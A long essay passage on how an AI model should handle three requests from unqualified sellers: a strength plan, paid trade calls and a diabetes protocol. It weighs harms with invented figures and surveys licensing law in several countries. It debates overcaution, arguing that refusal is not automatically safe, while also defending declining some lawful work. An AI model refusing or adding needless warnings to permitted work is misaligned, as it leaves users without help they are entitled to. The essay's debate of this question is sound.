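Someone who buys a beginner strength plan can partly judge it by whether they can lift more and whether anything hurts, and most mistakes do little harm. Optional certification seems enough for request A, since a trainer's name on the cover would help sell the plan and buyers could decide whether they cared. Requiring a reviewer would mainly stop harmless guides. This reasoning would not hold for a plan for people recovering from heart attacks.

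Request B does worse on both counts, because members can't tell skill from luck and may lose much more than the $499 fee. A registered adviser could check the lessons and remove, say, an example that ignores trading costs. The chat group is much harder to review, because members need to act on its messages within hours. An adviser who approved every message in time would in effect be running the group, and might still pick shares badly. Under the rule, the assistant could help with the reviewed lessons but would decline to write the trade calls unless an adviser took on that job.

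The rule fits request C best. Buyers can't judge the protocol, and a mistake can put them in hospital. A diabetes specialist would probably notice at once if the protocol failed to tell people on insulin to see their doctor before cutting carbohydrates. But approving the protocol doesn't make the individual coaching safe, because the specialist hasn't seen the buyers. The coaching needs a clinician who knows what medicines each client takes. If the seller can't find one, the assistant could still help them write about their own recovery, as long as the account doesn't tell readers to copy the treatment.

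## The case for helping on conditions

Most of what could go wrong with the lifter's programme comes from its text, which an assistant can fix. It can make the deadlifts lighter in the early weeks, put a page of health questions at the front and describe the lifter as a hobbyist. Buyers then get a safer plan than he had intended, and he doesn't have to pay a trainer $150.

On this middle view, the assistant helps if the advice is sound and the sales page is honest, but it refuses to invent credentials or results. It also leaves out advice that nobody can safely give without examining the buyer, such as what a particular diabetic should eat. The strength programme needs only a few changes to meet these conditions, while the diabetes protocol loses most of its contents.

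### Clients and safety codes

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out a method for weighing requests that could hurt other people. The document describes the character and behaviour Anthropic wants from Claude, its AI model, and Anthropic uses it in training. In an interview with Valentine (*Can AI Have a Moral Compass?*, 2026), Amanda Askell said the document should help Claude "use good judgment in difficult cases".

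When a user's wishes conflict with other people's wellbeing, Askell and colleagues want Claude to act like a builder who gives clients what they ask for but "won't violate safety codes that protect others". Such a builder will build a balcony without asking whether the client is an architect, but she adds a railing even if the client objects, because guests will lean on it. A building code sets the railing's height, and an inspector checks it. Workout e-books have no such code or inspector, so the assistant has to judge for itself what a safe one contains.

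Askell and colleagues list factors that should affect how heavily Claude weighs a possible harm, rather than setting out a code. Six of these factors separate the three requests fairly well.

| Factor | A: strength programme | B: course and trade calls | C: diabetes protocol and coaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Low for healthy beginners | Unknown, but one good year is little evidence of skill | High for buyers on insulin who have no doctor |
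| Severity | Usually a sore back | Lost savings | A collapse, possibly fatal |
| Breadth | Every buyer gets the same plan | All members may act on one message | Every buyer gets the same protocol |
| Counterfactual effect | Small, since free plans are everywhere | Small for trade calls, which need no assistant | Larger if other tools leave out the insulin warning |
| Consent | Fairly good if buyers know he is a hobbyist | Weak, since members can't tell skill from luck | Weak, since many buyers don't know the danger exists |
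| Vulnerability | Mostly healthy adults | Some people short of money | People with a disease |

They also treat harm that Claude does itself as worse than harm another person freely does with its help, just as a locksmith who burgles a house is more to blame than one whose student does.

Claude must then weigh these harms against the benefits, which include teaching people and helping them earn money. Askell and colleagues warn that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'". If the assistant turns the lifter away, he loses some income and his buyers lose a cheap plan, though nobody is likely to complain because the guide was never written.

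Under the constitution, Claude should refuse to call an uncertified lifter "certified" on a sales page because of the harm to buyers who believe it. Claude's honesty rules don't apply here, since they cover only what Claude itself asserts, and a sales page is the seller's assertion. Because the objection is to harm, Claude can still help with ordinary salesmanship. "The friendliest beginner programme you'll find" misleads hardly anyone, while a false nursing qualification on a diabetes guide could persuade someone to ignore their doctor.

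Askell and colleagues concede that relying on judgement makes it harder for people to predict what Claude will do or to check whether it did the right thing. Two lifters who word the same request differently may get different answers. The constitution favours firm rules when mistakes would be severe or when people would otherwise have a reason to manipulate the model. I think false credentials and invented results deserve a firm rule for the second reason, because a seller can always say that the certificate is arriving next month. I would leave the number of health questions a workout plan needs to judgement.

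### A thousand lifters

An assistant can't tell a careful lifter from a careless one. Askell and colleagues suggest that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message, because its answer works more like a policy than a single choice. In their example, users ask which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. Most are probably curious or want to avoid an accident, and the answer is easy to find, so Claude should probably give it. Claude should hesitate if the message asks for step-by-step instructions for making the gas. Askell and colleagues would also have Claude decline some tasks even if only one user in a million could use them to hurt others, and help with some others even if most users wanted to cause harm, because the damage would be small.

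When a seller asks for help, the assistant also has to consider the buyers, because most of the danger comes from well-meaning people who sell a bad plan. The figures in the next few paragraphs are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

Suppose 1,000 hobbyists send request A, and 300 of them publish a guide that finds 50 buyers each, for a total of 15,000. A plain AI draft seriously injures 1 buyer in 2,000, and adding health questions and warnings halves that rate. If the assistant refuses, 80 per cent of the 300 still publish, using a worse tool or a plan copied from a forum, and their guides injure 1 buyer in 1,000.

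| What the assistant does | Guides on sale | Buyers | Risk per buyer | Expected serious injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a plain draft | 300 | 15,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 7.5 |
| Adds health questions and warnings | 300 | 15,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 3.75 |
| Refuses | 240 | 12,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 12 |

Refusing keeps 60 guides off the market but still leads to the most injuries, because buyers of a guide published after a refusal run four times the risk of buyers of the careful version. Refusal would lead to fewer injuries than careful help only if fewer than 25 per cent of the 300 sellers published anyway.

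This result depends on the substitute being worse. If the assistant refused and the sellers got equally careful help from another one, their 240 guides would cause 3 injuries, compared with 3.75 if it had helped. When all the tools are equally safe, refusal always reduces injuries a little because fewer guides go on sale. The argument for helping then has to depend on the guides' benefits.

The calculation leaves out the good the guides do. Most of the 15,000 buyers come to no harm, and some get stronger or take up a habit that lasts for years. It also leaves out what people do when they can't find a guide to buy. Some would follow a free plan with risks of its own, and others would stay inactive, which also has risks. Sales are uneven too, so one guide with 10,000 buyers could matter more than all the rest together. And a helpful assistant might attract sellers who wouldn't otherwise have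 started, so helping could lead to more than 300 guides.

The result differs for Request C because a better draft removes less of the danger. With the same 300 sellers and 15,000 buyers, 3,000 people are at risk if one buyer in five takes insulin or another drug that can push blood sugar too low. If 2 per cent of them have a serious episode after following a plain protocol, there are 60 episodes. A warning on the first page prevents only a quarter of these, leaving 45, because some buyers skip it and others have no doctor to change their dose. If the assistant refuses and 80 per cent of the sellers publish a plain protocol anyway, there are 48.

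Neither result is good, but the assistant can offer to help the seller write an account of their own recovery that doesn't tell readers to copy it. Suppose half the sellers accept, and at-risk readers of these accounts have a tenth as many episodes as they would with a protocol without warnings. The 150 accounts then lead to 3 episodes. Of the 150 sellers who decline, 120 publish a protocol from elsewhere, which leads to another 24. The total of 27 is well below the 45 from protocols with warnings and the 48 from refusal. Even if only one seller in ten accepted, the offer would do slightly better than a protocol with warnings. If warnings prevented half the episodes, however, more than 40 per cent of sellers would have to accept. The answer for request C therefore depends on how well warnings work and how many sellers would accept the alternative.

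### What the lifter gets

The lifter should quickly get a complete programme. The assistant asks whether he has followed the plan himself and what equipment his buyers will have, then writes the twelve weeks of tables. It adds a page of questions trainers commonly ask new clients, about chest pain, fainting, heart disease, pregnancy and recent surgery, and tells anyone who answers yes to see a doctor first. It also gives buyers a rule for choosing a starting weight, such as one that leaves them able to do two or three more repetitions at the end of each set.

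If the draft adds weight too fast, the assistant slows the increases and tells the lifter. Askell and colleagues consider it a fault to deliver "a watered-down version of the task" without telling the user. If the lifter disagrees over a small difference, he should get his way. If he wants beginners to test their maximum deadlift in week two, the assistant can decline to write that week and explain why.

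The sales page might read: "I've lifted as a hobby for ten years. I'm not a certified coach. This is what I'd give a healthy friend who was starting out." The assistant would decline to write fake customer reviews or make "before and after" pictures of people who never did the programme. It can help the seller draft a standard reply to buyers who report sore knees, telling them to stop the exercise and see a physiotherapist if the pain continues.

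### What the trader gets

The assistant can write most of the trader's lessons, including how orders work, what trading costs, why people diversify and how to keep a record of every trade. It should ask for the trader's full record, including the losses, and compare it with an index fund over the same year. Suppose the trader made 18 per cent while the fund made 15. A student who had copied every trade with $10,000 would have earned $300 more than in the fund, which is less than the $499 price of the course. The trader could still honestly market the course to people who want to learn how trading works, but couldn't promise that it would pay for itself.

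The trade calls are harder to place because they aren't tailored to anyone, so the condition about examining an individual doesn't rule them out. But an assistant has other reasons to decline, since the trader may need to register as an adviser before selling the calls and has no good evidence that they work. It could instead help the trader run a group that discusses past trades. If the trader insists on naming shares, the assistant should at least ask whether the trader will own those shares at the time, because members' buying could push up the price and let the trader sell at a profit.

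It would also decline to answer the member with $8,000 and a baby due in March, but it could draft a reply in which the trader says they can't advise on anyone's own money.

### What the diabetes coach gets

The assistant would first ask the person who lowered their own blood sugar which medicines they took, who changed the doses and how long the improvement has lasted. The answers belong in the book, since readers need to know if a doctor was cutting the seller's insulin during that time. The assistant can then write up what the seller ate, how their readings changed and what went wrong, and include a list of questions for readers to ask their own doctors. It would change a title like "Reverse Type 2 Diabetes" to something like "How I Brought My Blood Sugar Down".

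It would decline to write a fasting schedule or carbohydrate targets for readers to follow, or to script the coaching. Under the constitution, a company building a product on Claude can switch on dietary advice beyond the usual safety limits, for example if it has confirmed medical supervision. A clinic could therefore get help that this seller can't.

The seller might ask for the protocol in pieces, first a week of menus, then a fasting timetable, then a message for a client whose blood sugar has dropped to 65. Only the last request looks unusual, because 65 is already too low. Askell and colleagues suggest that thinking in terms of policies can help Claude notice when a user has split up a harmful task. The assistant can still help the seller offer a service that doesn't depend on anyone's readings, such as cooking lessons for people whose own clinicians manage their medicines.

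### What sellers hear about the law

The assistant should also tell all three sellers about their own legal risk, in a few sentences. Before they take any money, the trader and the coach need to find out whether they require a licence. An injured buyer could sue the lifter, and the words "at your own risk" may not protect the lifter.

Advertising law applies to all of these sellers. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive advertising, and its *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) explain how it applies the law to customers' praise. A seller can be liable for a misleading testimonial even when the customer who gave it isn't. A photo of someone other than the real customer is deceptive if it misrepresents something important about the customer, so a seller can't use an AI-generated body to illustrate a real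 customer's results. Experience can qualify someone as an expert without a certificate if it gives them more knowledge than ordinary people have.

The guides include an example close to request C. An advertisement features someone whose cholesterol fell much more than is typical for users of the product, so the advertiser has to disclose the typical result. A diabetes coach who quotes an unusually successful client would have to do the same, but with only a handful of clients would have no typical result to disclose. FKKS's *Proposed FTC Settlement Provides Learnings for All*, a law firm commentary, says that "results may vary" is not enough, and neither is small print that contradicts the main claim.

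### Do disclaimers change what buyers believe?

A general disclaimer probably does very little. For *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) showed 52 people short passages of advice, some with lines such as "This is general information, not medical advice". Trust averaged 3.94 out of 5 and was highest for the medical passages. The position of the disclaimer made no significant difference to how much people said it had influenced them. But the study is small, and its measure of influence is doubtful, because people who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, almost as high as the 3.26 from people who saw one in a banner at the top.

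*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment on whether warnings change what people decide to do. In it, 2,610 people discussed a real personal dispute with a chatbot that took their side. A banner saying that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. Banners warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, a small change. But people who saw these warnings were about as sure that they were in the right as people who didn't, and no more willing to make up.

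Flattery about a quarrel is very different from a workout table, and people may doubt a plan more easily than they doubt themselves. Ibrahim and colleagues mention that fact-checkers' labels reduce belief in false content, but suggest that general warnings may fail because readers don't think the warnings apply to them. If so, a specific warning such as "If you take insulin, call your doctor before day one" should work better than "not medical advice", but their experiment didn't test this.

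Sources may help more than disclaimers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people relied less on an AI model's wrong answers when it gave sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. An assistant that adds a fluent explanation to every exercise may therefore make a bad plan more convincing, while a source gives a doubtful buyer something to check.

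If the health questions and warnings in the lifter's guide prevented no injuries, the careful version would cause 7.5 injuries, the same as the plain one. With the same invented numbers, refusing would then lead to fewer injuries than helping if fewer than half the sellers published anyway. If 80 per cent did, helping would still lead to fewer.

### Sellers who delete the warnings

Some sellers will delete a warning because it puts customers off. They can also change "hobbyist" back to "coach". Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) describes a team that monitors how people use its products, but the seller can make these edits in a word processor, so the assistant won't see the finished page and Anthropic probably won't either. Askell and colleagues point out that Claude isn't the only safeguard and needn't act as "the last line of defense". That is reasonable for request A, where a missing warning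 seldom leads to a serious injury.

Building precautions into the programme itself makes it matter less if a seller deletes the safety advice. A seller who removes the health page still has a plan that starts with light weights, and he would have to rewrite the tables to make it dangerous. If half the sellers removed every protection, the invented total for request A would rise from 3.75 injuries to about 5.6, still fewer than the 12 if the assistant refuses.

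The diet in a low-carbohydrate protocol can itself hurt someone on insulin, so the protocol's safety depends mostly on its warning, which the seller can delete. This is another reason for an assistant to offer the seller a personal account instead of a protocol with a warning on page one.

### Is this paternalism?

Paternalism means overriding people's choices for their own good. Adding health questions to the lifter's guide doesn't do that to him, because the questions protect his buyers. Askell and colleagues want Claude to respect what users decide about matters "within their own life and purview", and the lifter's purview doesn't include a buyer's back. An honest biography doesn't override the buyers' choices either, because they can still buy the plan, with more of the knowledge that Friedman thought they needed.

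The assistant can easily be too cautious, though. Askell and colleagues list faults such as refusing because of very unlikely harms, adding needless warnings and moralising at people who didn't ask. They suggest imagining two reporters, one writing about harm done by AI and the other about preachy assistants. Neither would object to a page of health questions, but the second would criticise a warning under each of the programme's 36 workouts, and buyers would soon stop reading the warnings.

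Declining to write the diabetes protocol is harder to defend against the charge. Some diabetics understand the danger, can adjust their own insulin and want to buy a stranger's plan. They are adults, and the assistant makes that plan harder for them to get because other buyers don't know the risk. They can still ask an assistant directly, which would probably help them more than the protocol, but it isn't what they chose.

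## When selling advice requires a licence

In the United States, the lifter can sell his strength programme without a licence, and a seller can also write about investing or diabetes without one. But recommending specific trades to paying members may require registration, and in many states it is illegal to coach individual diabetics without a professional licence. Most of these rules depend on whether the seller is advising a particular person, so a seller can often publish advice that would be illegal to give to one client.

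### Fitness plans

No US state licenses personal trainers. In 2014 the District of Columbia adopted a registration requirement for them but never implemented it. Louisiana licenses clinical exercise physiologists, who run exercise programmes under a doctor's supervision for patients with heart or lung disease, and every state licenses physical therapists. These laws are unlikely to affect the lifter as long as he writes for healthy people. If a buyer emails about a torn ligament and he replies with a rehabilitation plan, he is starting to do a physical therapist's job.

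Britain doesn't license trainers either, but France does. Anyone there who teaches or coaches a sport for pay needs a recognised diploma and a professional card, and working without the diploma can lead to a year in prison and a €15,000 fine. The rule is aimed at people who train others directly, and it's less clear whether it covers selling a downloadable plan.

### Diet advice

Rules on diet advice vary more between American states. Some states restrict only who may use the title "dietitian", so anyone may give diet advice under another title. Others also restrict who may assess a person's diet and recommend changes.

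Steve Cooksey of North Carolina did almost exactly what the seller in request C wants to do. After a hospital treated him for type 2 diabetes in 2009, he switched to a low-carbohydrate diet, lost weight and came off insulin. He blogged about it, answered readers' questions in an advice column and sold coaching to other diabetics. His site said that he had no medical training. In 2012 the state's dietetics board reviewed the site and marked it up. The board allowed him to describe his own diet, but objected to his telling a particular reader what to eat and to his paid coaching.

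Cooksey sued, and a judge dismissed the case because the board hadn't yet punished him. In *Cooksey v. Futch* (2013), the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit revived the case, holding that he could sue because fear of prosecution had led him to censor his own site. The court did not decide whether the board had violated his right to free speech. The board later loosened its guidelines and the case ended in 2015, so it doesn't establish a right to sell diet coaching.

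Heather Kokesch Del Castillo lost a similar case. She ran a health-coaching business legally in California and kept running it after moving to Florida, where the law didn't allow it. After a state investigator posed as a customer, Del Castillo had to pay about $750 in fines and costs. In *Del Castillo v. Secretary, Florida Department of Health* (2022), the Eleventh Circuit upheld Florida's law. It reasoned that assessing clients and drawing up diets for them is professional conduct, and that the law restricted her speech only as a side effect.

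Florida had by then relaxed the rule. Since 2020, people without a licence have been able to sell nutrition advice there unless the client is under a doctor's care for a disease that needs dietary treatment. Most weight-loss coaches therefore no longer need a licence, but they would still need one to advise many of the diabetics in request C. Oddly, they would need it for diabetics who have a doctor to adjust their insulin, but not for those who don't.

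### Naming trades

Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, someone who is in the business of advising others about securities for pay is an investment adviser, even if all the advice is in writing. Larger advisers register with the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and smaller ones with the states, which usually require an exam. The trader's trade calls meet this definition unless an exclusion applies, though lessons on how orders work normally would not.

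The most useful exclusion covers publishers of any genuine newspaper, magazine or financial publication "of general and regular circulation". Christopher Lowe tested its limits. The SEC revoked his registration after he was convicted of offences that included taking a client's money and stealing from a bank, but he kept publishing newsletters in which he told thousands of subscribers which shares to buy.

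In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court ruled in Lowe's favour. The majority held that Congress had meant to regulate personal advice to clients, and that Lowe was a publisher. His newsletters gave every reader the same advice. There was no evidence that he profited by trading in the shares he recommended, and he didn't time the issues to particular market events. Three other justices agreed with the result but relied on the First Amendment. Lowe's record was far worse than a typical hobbyist's, so the exclusion for publishers doesn't depend on their qualifications.

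All members of the chat group in request B see the same message, as readers of Lowe's newsletter did. But a message telling members to buy before noon is a response to that morning's market. The trader may already own the shares, and members can write back with questions about their own money.

A federal judge in Illinois considered a similar business in *SEC v. Park* (2000). Yun Soo Oh Park, who called himself Tokyo Joe, charged a monthly fee for stock picks by email and in an online chat room. The SEC alleged that he bought shares before recommending them, sold them once members had pushed up the price, and gave some members individual advice. Park argued that he was a publisher like Lowe. The judge refused to dismiss the case, and Park settled, so the court never made a final ruling.

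A trader who posts a weekly commentary, owns none of the shares it covers and never discusses a member's finances has a reasonable claim to the exclusion. The claim is much weaker if the trader posts buy and sell recommendations during the trading day, and weaker still if they answer the member who has $8,000 and a baby due in March.

### Treating a disease

Every state forbids practising medicine without a licence. In New York, doing so is a felony, and the definition of practising medicine covers diagnosing, treating, operating or prescribing for any human disease, pain, injury, deformity or physical condition. A person can break such a law without touching a patient or supplying a drug. For example, a coach who reads a client's glucose log and sets a diet to bring the numbers down is arguably treating a disease.

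Licensing rules can treat books differently. Norman Dacey, who wasn't a lawyer, wrote *How to Avoid Probate!*, a bestseller full of legal forms for readers to fill in themselves. New York lawyers tried to stop him from selling it, but in 1967 the state's highest court sided with Dacey because he was writing for the public and had no clients. The seller in request C could rely on the same distinction for a written account.

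California lets unlicensed people offer some kinds of treatment if they tell clients in writing that they aren't licensed doctors, describe their training, and have clients sign to confirm they were told. They may not prescribe drugs or tell a client to stop taking a prescribed one. A few other states, including Minnesota, have similar laws. A diabetes coach could probably work under California's rules, but would lose their protection by telling a client to skip insulin. The law closely resembles the middle view, since it replaces the licence with disclosure and a short list of things the coach must not do.

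### Is advice protected speech?

Licensing rules for advice restrict what people may say, so sellers have challenged them under the First Amendment. The result often depends on how strictly a court examines the rule. Under strict scrutiny, a state must show that its law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and most laws fail. Under intermediate scrutiny, the law must serve an important interest without restricting substantially more speech than necessary. Under rational-basis review, which the Eleventh Circuit applied to Del Castillo, the state needs only a sensible reason and nearly always wins.

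Some appeals courts used to treat "professional speech" as a separate category with less protection. The Supreme Court rejected this in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), a 5–4 ruling for pregnancy centres that opposed abortion. California had required licensed centres to post a notice about state-funded services, including abortion. The Court said professionals' speech gets less protection when a state requires them to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about their services, or when it regulates their conduct in a way that incidentally affects what they say.

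The Court also blocked a rule that made unlicensed centres say they had no licence, on site and in advertisements, in as many as 13 languages. This affects requests A to C because a state might want to require hobbyists to say on their sales pages that they have no credentials. The state would have to show a real need for the notice and keep the burden small. Those limits don't apply to an assistant that includes the same statement in a draft.

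The dispute came up again in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). Kaley Chiles is a licensed counsellor in Colorado who offers only talk therapy. Colorado barred licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, but let them offer acceptance and support. The Court ruled 8–1 for Chiles, holding that the law, as applied to her conversations, discriminated by viewpoint and that the lower courts should have examined it much more strictly. It sent the case back to them.

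Chiles had a licence and objected to what Colorado forbade her to say, whereas the three sellers have no licence. In his majority opinion, Justice Neil Gorsuch separated the question of who may hold a licence from the question of what a licensed professional may say. He wrote that licensing laws have traditionally addressed "what qualifications an individual must possess", and that an interest in qualifications doesn't automatically let a state dictate a professional's point of view. Colorado conceded that unlicensed "life coaches" could lawfully give the advice it had forbidden Chiles to give.

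Two parts of the opinion could still help unlicensed sellers. The Court said that a law that restricts only speech in the case at hand can't escape close review just because it mostly regulates conduct. That is hard to reconcile with the reasoning in Del Castillo's case, since she too did little but talk and write. The Court also wanted persuasive evidence of a long tradition before giving a type of speech less protection, and it called counsellor licensing, which began in 1976, fairly recent. Most dietitian licences are newer than that, while states have licensed doctors since the nineteenth century. A challenge to diet coaching rules therefore looks more promising than a challenge to the rules on practising medicine.

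The justices left much of this open. Elena Kagan, joined by Sonia Sotomayor, wrote separately that a health-care law that restricts speech on a subject regardless of viewpoint would raise "a different and more difficult question". Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, thought the decision endangered ordinary regulation of medicine. The constitutional scholar Erwin Chemerinsky asked on SCOTUSblog whether states could still effectively regulate any professional speech, such as a therapist's advice to commit suicide.

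*Upsolve v. James* deals more directly with unlicensed advice. Upsolve is a nonprofit that wants to train people who aren't lawyers to help New Yorkers sued over debts. In 70 to 90 per cent of these cases the defendant never responds and loses automatically, even though many of the claims have no merit. The state provides a one-page form for answering, but its boxes include terms like "equitable doctrine of laches". John Udo-Okon, a pastor in the South Bronx, wanted to explain the form to people for free, and 114 people signed a petition saying they wanted his help. New York law forbade it because he would be giving legal advice to particular clients without a licence.

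A district judge blocked New York from enforcing the rule in 2022. The Second Circuit's *Upsolve, Inc. v. James* (2025) reversed that decision. The appeals court agreed with Upsolve that individual legal advice is speech. But it held that the rule is neutral about content, because it applies whatever the adviser says and whichever side the adviser helps. The rule therefore has to meet only intermediate scrutiny. The court noted that people remain free to publish books and guides on legal subjects.

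A different judge, Lewis Kaplan, then upheld the rule on 6 March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Upholds New York's Limits on Unauthorized Practice of Law* (2026) reproduces much of his opinion. He wrote that Upsolve could post its whole training guide online, "complete with all the same advice" about when to raise each defence, but couldn't tell a specific person which defences to raise. Kaplan thought incompetent advice was most likely to do harm when someone gave it to a person about their own case. He accepted that New York could have asked for less training, but under intermediate scrutiny that choice belonged to the legislature. He gave no weight to Upsolve's promise that its advice would be accurate, because the rule has to work for everyone who might want to give such advice.

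The ruling nearly settles the matter for the three sellers in New York, at least for now. Each can publish a guide, however poor their credentials, but a state that licenses individual advice can stop them from giving it. The ruling also counts against Friedman's argument about people who go without advice. Udo-Okon lost even though he charged nothing, had an expert-reviewed guide and wanted to help people who mostly had no lawyer.

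The Supreme Court declined to hear Upsolve's appeal on 30 March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Debt Group's Free Speech Suit* (2026). It decided Chiles's case the next day. Upsolve has since appealed against Kaplan's ruling. Berry and Greenberg's *Upsolve v. James* (2026) describes a brief supporting Upsolve from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The Second Circuit may have to decide whether its approach is still valid after *Chiles*. Until a court rules otherwise, a seller who relies on the First Amendment to coach diabetics is taking a considerable risk.

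### Britain

Britain is stricter than the United States about share tips. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, advising on investments as a business generally requires authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Someone without it can commit an offence by recommending a particular share, even if every reader gets the same recommendation. The law exempts newspapers and other periodicals, but not those whose main purpose is to give tips. Lowe's newsletter would probably have needed authorisation in Britain.

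Advertising investments without authorisation is a separate offence, unless an authorised firm has approved the message. The rule also covers invitations to buy investment advice, so the sales page for the trader's chat group could break the law before the trader had named any shares. Each offence carries up to two years in prison.

The FCA has used these powers against social media influencers. Aaron Chalmers, a reality television star with more than two million Instagram followers, and Jason Agbodza promoted an unauthorised currency-trading scheme (Professional Adviser, *Geordie Shore star and finfluencer sentenced for promoting high-risk investments*, 2026). Both pleaded guilty, and on 19 November 2026 a London court fined Chalmers £3,072 and Agbodza £1,173, plus costs (Coleman, *Aaron Chalmers Fined £3,072 for Illegal FX Promotion*, 2026).

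Seven other influencers, with 4.5 million followers between them, had already pleaded guilty over a similar scheme. The FCA's *Influencers fined for issuing unauthorised financial promotions* lists fines of £600 to £3,750 for five of them and discharges without a fine for the other two. The scheme involved contracts for difference, which are bets on price movements, often with borrowed money. The FCA has said 80 per cent of customers lose money on them.

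These influencers were advertising someone else's scheme rather than selling their own advice. Request B is closer to the account they were promoting. Fortune (2024) reported that the FCA had charged two people over the Instagram account, which gave advice on when to buy and sell these contracts. Request B is closer still to the business of John Burford, who sold trade alerts without authorisation. According to the FCA's *John Burford sentenced to 2 years in prison for £1 million investment fraud*, he was sentenced to two years for defrauding investors and a concurrent year for each of three offences under the 2000 Act. An honest trader could still face those three charges.

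The small fines for the influencers may not deter many people, since someone with a popular account could earn more from one advertisement. A criminal conviction is a bigger deterrent, especially for people who hope to work in finance.

Britain regulates health advice less strictly than many American states. It has no general offence of treating people without a medical licence, but it does protect some titles. The coach in request C could therefore advise diabetics but couldn't pretend to be a registered doctor or use the title "dietitian". Anyone can use the title "nutritionist". Britain's advertising code, which the industry runs itself, is closer to the stricter view in this debate. Under the code, marketers shouldn't offer treatment for conditions that need medical supervision, such as diabetes, unless a suitably qualified health professional supervises it.

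### India and China

In India, a person who recommends particular shares for pay generally has to register with the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI). Many unregistered sellers have called their products education. In January 2025 SEBI tried to stop this by telling educators not to discuss named shares using prices from the previous three months. Teachers could still explain older charts, but the rule made it hard to present current trading tips as lessons.

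In December 2025 SEBI barred Avadhut Sathe and his trading academy from the market and ordered the seizure of about 5.46 billion rupees, roughly $60 million. It said the academy had recommended particular shares to students during live trading without registration. The order was interim, and the academy contested it. A $499 course with trade calls is a tiny version of the same business, and calling it a course wouldn't protect the trader in India.

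India limits the practice of medicine to registered practitioners. Under government guidelines from 2023, influencers who present themselves as health experts should make clear that their content is no substitute for professional advice. General tips, such as exercising regularly, are exempt if they don't promote a product or target a disease. The lifter's programme is a product, so he should probably include the disclaimer if he presents himself as an expert.

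A Chinese code of conduct from June 2022 says that people who livestream about medicine, law, education or finance should hold the relevant professional qualification, and that platforms should check it. Regulators extended these checks to other individual accounts in 2023 and tightened them for medical content in August 2025. In October 2025 news sites around the world reported that China had started to require a degree from any influencer who discusses these subjects, but the reports seem to have overstated what was new.

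The Chinese rules require a professional qualification, not just any degree, and platforms do much of the enforcement. The rules cover public posts and streams, including general information that American and British law would not restrict. In China, the seller in request C could therefore have trouble publishing even an account of their own experience if the platform classed it as medical education. The rules don't mention workout plans.

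In April 2026, 17 regulators from around the world took part in an FCA-led week of action against illegal financial influencers (FCA, 2026). Malinga (2026) reported in *Unlicensed SA finfluencers face enforcement action* that South Africa's regulator has fined several people for giving financial advice without authorisation.

### AI posing as a professional

Some American states have passed laws about AI systems presented as professionals. Since January 2026, California has prohibited AI products and their advertising from using words or titles that suggest the advice comes from a licensed health professional. Oregon doesn't let AI systems use the title of nurse. Illinois and Nevada restrict the use of AI in therapy, and New York's bill S7263 would go further by covering advice from many licensed professions.

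These laws mostly don't apply to the three sellers, because the buyer never talks to the AI. The lifter publishes the programme under his own name, and no machine claims to be a trainer. The laws might apply if a seller replaced the coaching calls with a chatbot called "Dr. Kim", or advertised an AI product with an invented doctor. A human who falsely claims to be a doctor or dietitian usually breaks older laws on professional titles, whoever wrote the biography.

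### When the buyer could live anywhere

The table shows how the three requests would probably fare if the seller and all the buyers lived in the same country and the seller made no false claims about results or credentials.

| | United States | Britain | India | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: strength programme | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful, with a disclaimer if he poses as an expert | Probably lawful |
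| B: general investing lessons | Lawful | Lawful if they don't promote investments | Lawful if they avoid recent prices of named shares | Platforms may require a financial qualification |
| B: paid trade calls | May need registration | Need authorisation | Need registration | Need a securities licence |
| C: account of own recovery | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful, with a disclaimer | Platforms may require a medical qualification |
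| C: individual diabetes coaching | Illegal in many states without a licence | Lawful without a protected title, but restricted in advertising | Illegal if it amounts to practising medicine | Illegal if it amounts to medical treatment |

An online shop can sell in all four countries at once, and the law where the buyer lives often applies as well as the law where the seller lives. For instance, Britain's advertising offence covers messages from abroad that can have an effect in Britain, and American states usually treat medical advice as given where the patient is.

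Selling advice across state lines can mean having to register in several states. Under federal law, an American state can't require registration from a small investment adviser who has no office there and has had fewer than six clients there in the past year. Suppose the trader counts as an adviser and has two hundred members spread across the country in proportion to population. About nine states would have at least six members each, from California with 23 to North Carolina with six or seven. The trader could need to register in all nine and in their home state.

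The assistant knows less than the trader does. It can ask where the seller lives and plans to sell, but the seller may not know where next month's buyers will come from. If the assistant followed the strictest law anywhere, it might refuse to help a lifter in Ohio because of a French rule on sports instructors, but under the most lenient law it could write buy and sell recommendations for someone in Manchester who would break the law by sending them.

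A better approach is to look at what the seller will do. A general guide for healthy people is lawful almost everywhere, so the assistant can write the lifter's programme without asking where he is. Paid trade calls and individual treatment of a disease need permission in so many places that, before helping, the assistant should ask whether the seller has it. If the seller says no permission is needed, the assistant can ask which exemption applies. It can't check the answer, but a trader who has never heard of the publisher's exclusion probably hasn't looked into the law.

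The assistant can also help sellers stay within the law. A shop can limit sales to certain countries, and a trader can discuss last year's trades instead of this morning's. For request C, leaving out the coaching removes most of the licensing problem in the United States.

Licensing rules don't remove the danger to buyers. In most American states, a seller could lawfully publish a diabetes protocol that leaves out a warning about insulin, but would need a licence to phone a reader and help them adjust their diet safely.

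## How buyers of unqualified advice have been harmed

An unqualified seller can harm a buyer by giving wrong advice, or by giving passable advice and lying about what it will achieve. Court and regulatory records help distinguish the two, because whoever brings a case has to state what the seller did wrong.

### Trade alerts from traders who lost money

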